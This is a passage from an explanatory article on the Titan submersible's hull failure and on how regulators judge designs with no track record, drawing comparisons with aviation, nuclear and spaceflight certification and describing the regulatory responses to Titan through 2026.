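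The Canadian investigators put more weight on the dives. They concluded that, because of weak material and defects, damage probably accumulated on each dive until the hull failed. In their view, nobody can establish whether the bang caused the change in strain, because OceanGate never inspected the hull thoroughly afterwards.

Slow accumulation of damage alone does not easily explain the depth at which the hull failed. The hull held at 3,840 metres on dive 82 and collapsed at 3,363, so it lost at least 12% of its strength in less than a year, during which its only other deep dive was to 2,954 metres. This makes a separate event in the off-season more likely. But separations between layers can spread suddenly, and each strain gauge measured only the patch of hull beneath it, so all of them could have missed a growing fault elsewhere. The collapse also crushed the computer whose data might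 have settled the question.

OceanGate could have tested whether the hull was still sound without knowing the cause. It could have put the empty hull back in the pressure chamber in the spring of 2023, or sent it down with nobody aboard, as it had done with the first hull. A pass would have shown that the hull could still withstand the pressure after the winter and, if the test was repeated after the long tows, after its time at sea, though not how many dives were left. None of Titan's 2023 dives before 18 June went below 10 metres, so the dive that day, with five people inside, was the hull's first deep loading since the previous July.

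## How regulators judge a design with no track record

The submersible Titan carried paying passengers to the Titanic although no authority had inspected or approved it. According to the NTSB, every other submersible that could go as deep met the standards of a navy or a classification society, a private body that writes rules for ships and checks that ships follow them. When the builder of a new machine has no failure data, an authority can only decide what other evidence to accept, or limit the harm if that evidence turns out to be wrong.

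### Written codes

The simplest method is to require every design to follow a code with fixed safety factors and tests. ASME, the society behind the American boiler code, publishes one, PVHO-1, for pressure vessels that hold people, including submersibles, diving bells and hospital oxygen chambers. OceanGate took its minimum safety factor of 1.5 from the 2012 edition, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada. PVHO-1 also limits acrylic windows of standard shapes to 10,000 pressure cycles or 40,000 hours under pressure, whichever comes first, and requires makers to proof-test each window before use.

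Such a code formalizes the argument from borrowed experience. Windows of certain shapes, made from a certain plastic to a certain thickness, have lasted, so a new window of the same kind should last too. ASME's committees can extend the code to a new material by publishing a "code case", which sets the conditions for the material's use.

Titan's window is an example of a design outside the code. OceanGate wanted it flat on the inside and curved on the outside, a non-standard shape. The manufacturer said it could not issue a PVHO certificate, and rated the window for 6.5 MPa, the pressure at about 650 metres. (The NTSB gives the rating as 1,000 metres.) The pressure at the Titanic wreck is about 40 MPa. The manufacturer advised OceanGate to test the window further and to buy a second one, of standard shape, that could go to 4,000 metres, but OceanGate did neither, to save money.

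The window then went to the wreck 13 times, at about six times its rated pressure, and investigators traced the implosion to the carbon-fibre cylinder rather than the window. That doesn't show the rating was wrong, because acrylic slowly deforms under a steady load, so ratings are set far below the pressure that would break a window in a quick test. The maker had rated the window to the depth the existing evidence supported, and nobody had found out how deep it could go.

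### Equivalent safety

Authorities can also approve a design that breaks a rule if it is as safe as one that follows it. Under the rules for small American passenger vessels (46 CFR 175.540), the Coast Guard may approve a substitute that provides "a level of safety equivalent to that established by specific provisions" of those rules. The builder has to prove the equivalence, with tests if necessary.

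The Coast Guard has no design standards written for submersibles, so its officials try to match the safety of a surface craft of similar size and use. This is hard to do because passengers 3,800 metres down can't escape to a life raft. The Coast Guard's 1993 guide for passenger submersibles deals with this by restricting where they operate, which suits tourist trips over a reef much better than deep exploration. It advises keeping to water no deeper than the craft's rated depth or the depth rescuers can reach, which is 45 metres for ordinary divers. OceanGate once discussed certifying an older submersible, Antipodes, but a former Coast Guard captain said the depth limit and the requirements for licensed pilots and fixed routes made that unfeasible.

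Under 14 CFR 21.16, the FAA writes extra rules for an aircraft, called special conditions, if the ordinary rules are inadequate because of "a novel or unusual design feature". These conditions must establish "a level of safety equivalent to that established in the regulations".

A special condition can be sensible and still fail, as the FAA's 2007 condition for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries did. It required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Boeing's engineers drove a nail into one cell to short-circuit it. The cell gave off smoke, but the cells beside it did not catch fire. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours.

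In January 2013, two batteries on different aircraft overheated within two weeks, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimated failure rate had been right, the chance of two such events by then would have been about 1 in 20,000. The FAA grounded the aircraft. Boeing changed the battery and sealed it in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft, so that passengers would be safe even if a battery burned. The FAA had identified the right danger in 2007, but it had accepted a test that did not reproduce how a cell would fail in service.

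### Prototypes with extra restrictions

In the United States, 10 CFR 50.43(e) gives applicants two ways to support a new type of nuclear reactor. The first is to demonstrate each safety feature "through either analysis, appropriate test programs, experience, or a combination thereof", show that the features work together, and have enough data to check the computer models used in the safety analysis. The second is to build a prototype plant and test it over a sufficient range of normal and accident conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may then "impose additional requirements on siting, safety features, or operational conditions" to protect the public and staff during the tests.

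Regulators restrict the prototype because nobody yet knows how likely it is to fail. They can't reduce that uncertainty before the tests, but they can limit the damage from a failure, for instance by requiring a remote site, a stronger containment building or lower power. The owner of the example tank could do the same by putting it in a pit and filling it by remote control. Even a 5% chance of bursting might then be acceptable, because nobody would be near the tank.

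Applicants usually prefer not to pay for a full prototype. Westinghouse's AP600 reactor, which cools itself in an emergency by gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps, won approval in 1999 under an earlier version of the rule. Westinghouse relied on scaled test rigs, including a quarter-height one at Oregon State University. The NRC therefore had to judge whether water and steam would behave in the reactor as they did in the rigs, a question of similarity that arises with any scale model.

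### Consent without approval

The United States doesn't certify commercial spacecraft as safe for the people aboard, and 51 U.S.C. 50905 requires a company to tell each passenger so in writing. FAA rules also require the company to describe the known hazards that could kill or seriously injure passengers, state that there are unknown hazards, and disclose the safety record of vehicles that have carried people. The passenger must then consent in writing.

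People on the ground have not consented to the risk, so the FAA sets numerical limits to protect them. For each launch, the expected number of casualties among the public may not exceed 1 in 10,000, and the risk to any one person may not exceed 1 in a million.

In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from regulating commercial spacecraft to protect their passengers, so that companies could experiment with designs before rules constrained them. In 2024 it extended the ban to January 2028. The main exception lets the FAA restrict a design feature or practice that has already killed or seriously injured someone aboard, or come close to doing so. The FAA therefore usually has to wait for an accident or near miss, whereas most safety regulators try to act before one happens.

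The FAA requires a company to verify how its vehicle performs in flight before carrying passengers, and "verification must include flight testing" (14 CFR 460.17). The rule doesn't specify how many flights are needed, and at 95% confidence, a single success would rule out only failure rates above 95%.

Consent is a reasonable basis for exposing passengers to a risk if they know roughly how large it is. Titan's passengers signed waivers that mentioned death, but the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* found that OceanGate's Stockton Rush had misrepresented Titan as indestructible on the basis of unconfirmed safety margins, which gave passengers a false sense of safety. Even an honest operator could not have told them the risk, because nobody had measured it.

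### Limiting Factor

Some one-off designs do get through the process. In 2015 the American investor Victor Vescovo asked Triton Submarines, a Florida company, to build a craft that could take him to the deepest point of every ocean. The deepest, the Challenger Deep in the Pacific, is about 10,900 metres down. Two crewed vessels had reached it, one in 1960 and one in 2012, each only once. Vescovo wanted a vessel that could make the dive repeatedly.

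Triton's engineers chose a two-person titanium sphere with a wall 90 mm thick. A sphere spreads the pressure evenly, and laboratories had measured the strength and fatigue life of that titanium alloy for decades, so the material and the ways it could fail were familiar even though the sphere was new. Before anyone dived in it, the builders had it tested in a pressure chamber in Russia to at least 20% above the pressure at the bottom of the Challenger Deep. Titan's margin over the depth of the Titanic was 9%.

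The submersible Limiting Factor made four dives to the Challenger Deep and one to another deep trench floor nearby between 28 April and 7 May 2019. Jonathan Struwe, a surveyor from the classification society DNV, rode to the bottom on one of these dives. DNV classed the vessel for dives to 11,000 metres, and it has since returned to the Challenger Deep many times.

The five successful dives were weak evidence by themselves, because they ruled out only failure rates above 45% per dive. DNV got better reasons for confidence from the material data, the design review and the proof test. The dives checked what those could not, such as whether the seals, electronics and thrusters worked together at full depth.

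To keep a vessel in class, owners must submit to periodic surveys and tell the society about any damage, repair or modification that might affect its class. The society can withdraw the vessel's certificate. Guidelines published in 2001 by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, recommend that authorities survey passenger submersibles every year and in dry dock at least every three years. They also recommend a maintenance manual that gives the expected service life of the pressure hull, which OceanGate could not have given for Titan.

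If Titan had been classed, OceanGate might have had to report the loud bang after dive 80, and a surveyor could have refused to let it dive again without an inspection. This safeguard would still have depended on the company's honesty and judgement.

### The billion-hour target

Nobody can show by testing that an aircraft meets the billion-hour target, which applies separately to each possible catastrophic failure. The FAA's guidance on aircraft systems explains where the figure came from. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and shared the risk among them:

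1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

For hardware, engineers can reach such a figure by combining measured failure rates. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 1 in a billion, provided the failures are independent. A single cause that disables all three, such as debris from a burst engine, invalidates the calculation, so designers also have to look for shared causes.

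Software has no comparable measured rates, so Western aviation authorities judge it by how developers wrote and checked it. Their usual guidance, DO-178C, sets out 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. One objective for the most critical software is to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and the wheels are turning, three tests are enough, with both conditions true in one and a different condition false in each of the other two. A decision with ten conditions may need only 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

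Nobody has shown that software meeting all 71 objectives fails less than once in a billion hours. The best evidence for the approach is the good record of airliners whose software developers worked this way, so the approach relies on new aircraft resembling old ones. It also checks software mainly against its requirements, which may be wrong. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight control function repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its designers had specified. Boeing had not classed a malfunction of that function as catastrophic, so it had not applied the strictest checks to the software.

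Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for two lines of argument about software that protects a reactor. The developers must show "production excellence", meaning that they followed good practice from specification to final testing. Independent reviewers must then examine the finished product. Their "confidence-building measures" can include statistical testing, running the software through thousands of simulated emergencies chosen at random.

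Statistical testing is practical for a shutdown system because the reliability target is lower and the system is rarely needed. It may have to act only about once a year, and regulators may accept a claim that it fails no more than once in 1,000 or 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, testers need 3,000 successes without a failure to support the 1 in 1,000 claim at 95% confidence. If each simulated emergency takes ten minutes, testing takes about three weeks. The 1 in 10,000 claim takes about seven months.

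A second argument helps only if it doesn't share a mistake with the first. If each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 400. But suppose there is a 2% chance that the specification misstates what the reactor needs. If it does, the developers will have built the wrong system, and the testers may mark its wrong answers as correct. The remaining doubt is at least 2%, however many tests they run.

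### Does approval hold back new designs?

In its 2019 article "Why Isn't Titan Classed?", OceanGate argued that classification societies could take years to approve new ideas because they had no standards for things like carbon-fibre hulls and acoustic monitoring. The company called having to bring outsiders up to speed before real-world testing an "anathema to rapid innovation".

OceanGate had a point about the standards. To class Titan, a society would have had to agree with the builder on what evidence was enough for a carbon-fibre hull, which takes longer than checking a steel one against existing rules. But societies do have a procedure for new technology, and Limiting Factor took only about four years from Vescovo's request to its dives in the Challenger Deep. OceanGate began designing a carbon-fibre submersible in 2013 and first reached the Titanic in 2021. Much of the time added by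 classing would have been spent measuring the strength of the finished material and testing a hull to failure, which OceanGate needed to do anyway.

Cost also mattered. OceanGate had planned to class Titan with Lloyd's Register or DNV. Its first director of engineering told investigators that Rush was paying for the process himself and was under great pressure for funding. In 2018 members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, drafted a letter warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could have results ranging "from minor to catastrophic", and dozens of people in the industry signed it. The society never formally sent the letter, but one signatory said Rush had seen it and called classification "too expensive" and "not doable".

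A more serious objection is that outside reviewers may share the builder's mistakes. Britain's Air Registration Board agreed with de Havilland that the Comet's cabin would not fail from fatigue, and the FAA accepted Boeing's nail test. When a failure mode is new to everyone, a second group of engineers with the same training may not find it either.

That objection doesn't excuse Titan. Engineers already knew that a new kind of hull needs a life test, and a competent reviewer would probably have asked for one. Independent approval is most useful for catching omissions like this.

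### After the Titan

An approval process also has to apply to the people most likely to avoid it. Until December 1993, American law treated a submersible with six or fewer passengers as an uninspected vessel. Congress then required inspection of any small submersible with at least one paying passenger. Builders responded by describing their craft as something other than tourist submersibles. Tourist craft made up 37% of the submersibles built from 1960 to 1993 but only 18% of those built from 1994 to 2017, while the share classed as "other" rose from almost nothing to 68%. OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists" and described Titan as "experimental", a category the Coast Guard does not have for vessels that carry passengers.

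The U.S. Coast Guard's investigators named the lack of effective rules for submersibles and novel vessels as a contributing cause of the accident. In August 2025 they recommended that operators submit dive and emergency plans to local Coast Guard officials, and that the agency work with the International Maritime Organization to define passenger submersibles and extend safety requirements on the high seas. The Coast Guard said its Commandant would review the report, then announce the agency's position in a Final Action Memorandum.

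In October 2025 the NTSB made four recommendations to the Coast Guard:

1. Commission a panel of experts to study submersibles, including how they fail, how storage and towing affect them, and whether all of them should be inspected whatever their category.
2. Write American regulations based on the panel's findings, and ask Congress for new powers if necessary.
3. Update the 1993 guide, which still describes the law as it was before Congress changed it.
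4. Propose that the IMO make its 2001 guidelines mandatory.

In 2005 Transport Canada, the government's transport department, adopted a policy applying the IMO guidelines to passenger submersibles on domestic voyages. It did not publish the policy, few of its officials knew about it, and nobody applied it to Titan. In 2021 an observer from the fisheries department joined an OceanGate expedition and reported back that Titan had no approval, no insurance and a hull of unusual material. Transport Canada's safety officials never contacted OceanGate. They had concluded that oversight was sufficient because Titan's support ship was Canadian and certified.

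In April 2026 Transport Canada issued a bulletin with requirements for passenger submersibles in Canadian waters. Two months later the Transportation Safety Board of Canada called the bulletin a step in the right direction but pointed out that bulletins are not enforceable. It recommended making the IMO guidelines compulsory for every crewed submersible that is registered in Canada, uses a Canadian support ship or operates in Canadian waters. That rule would have covered Titan because both of its support ships were Canadian.

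Some practical cooperation has followed. In *USCG Update and Report* (2026), Jon Wallace of PSUBS, a group for people who build and operate their own submersibles, described better relations with the Coast Guard over recreational diving and rescue planning. In May 2026, international working groups were still discussing guidance on notifying rescuers before dives. *From Dali to Titan, NTSB Finds the Same Safety Problems Repeating* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in September the NTSB included Titan among 49 accidents in a marine safety review.

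The larger changes are taking longer. As of late 2026, the Coast Guard does not appear to have announced its Final Action Memorandum, an expert panel or new regulations. When the Canadian investigators reported in June, no international convention included the IMO guidelines, so they were binding only in countries that had written them into their own law.
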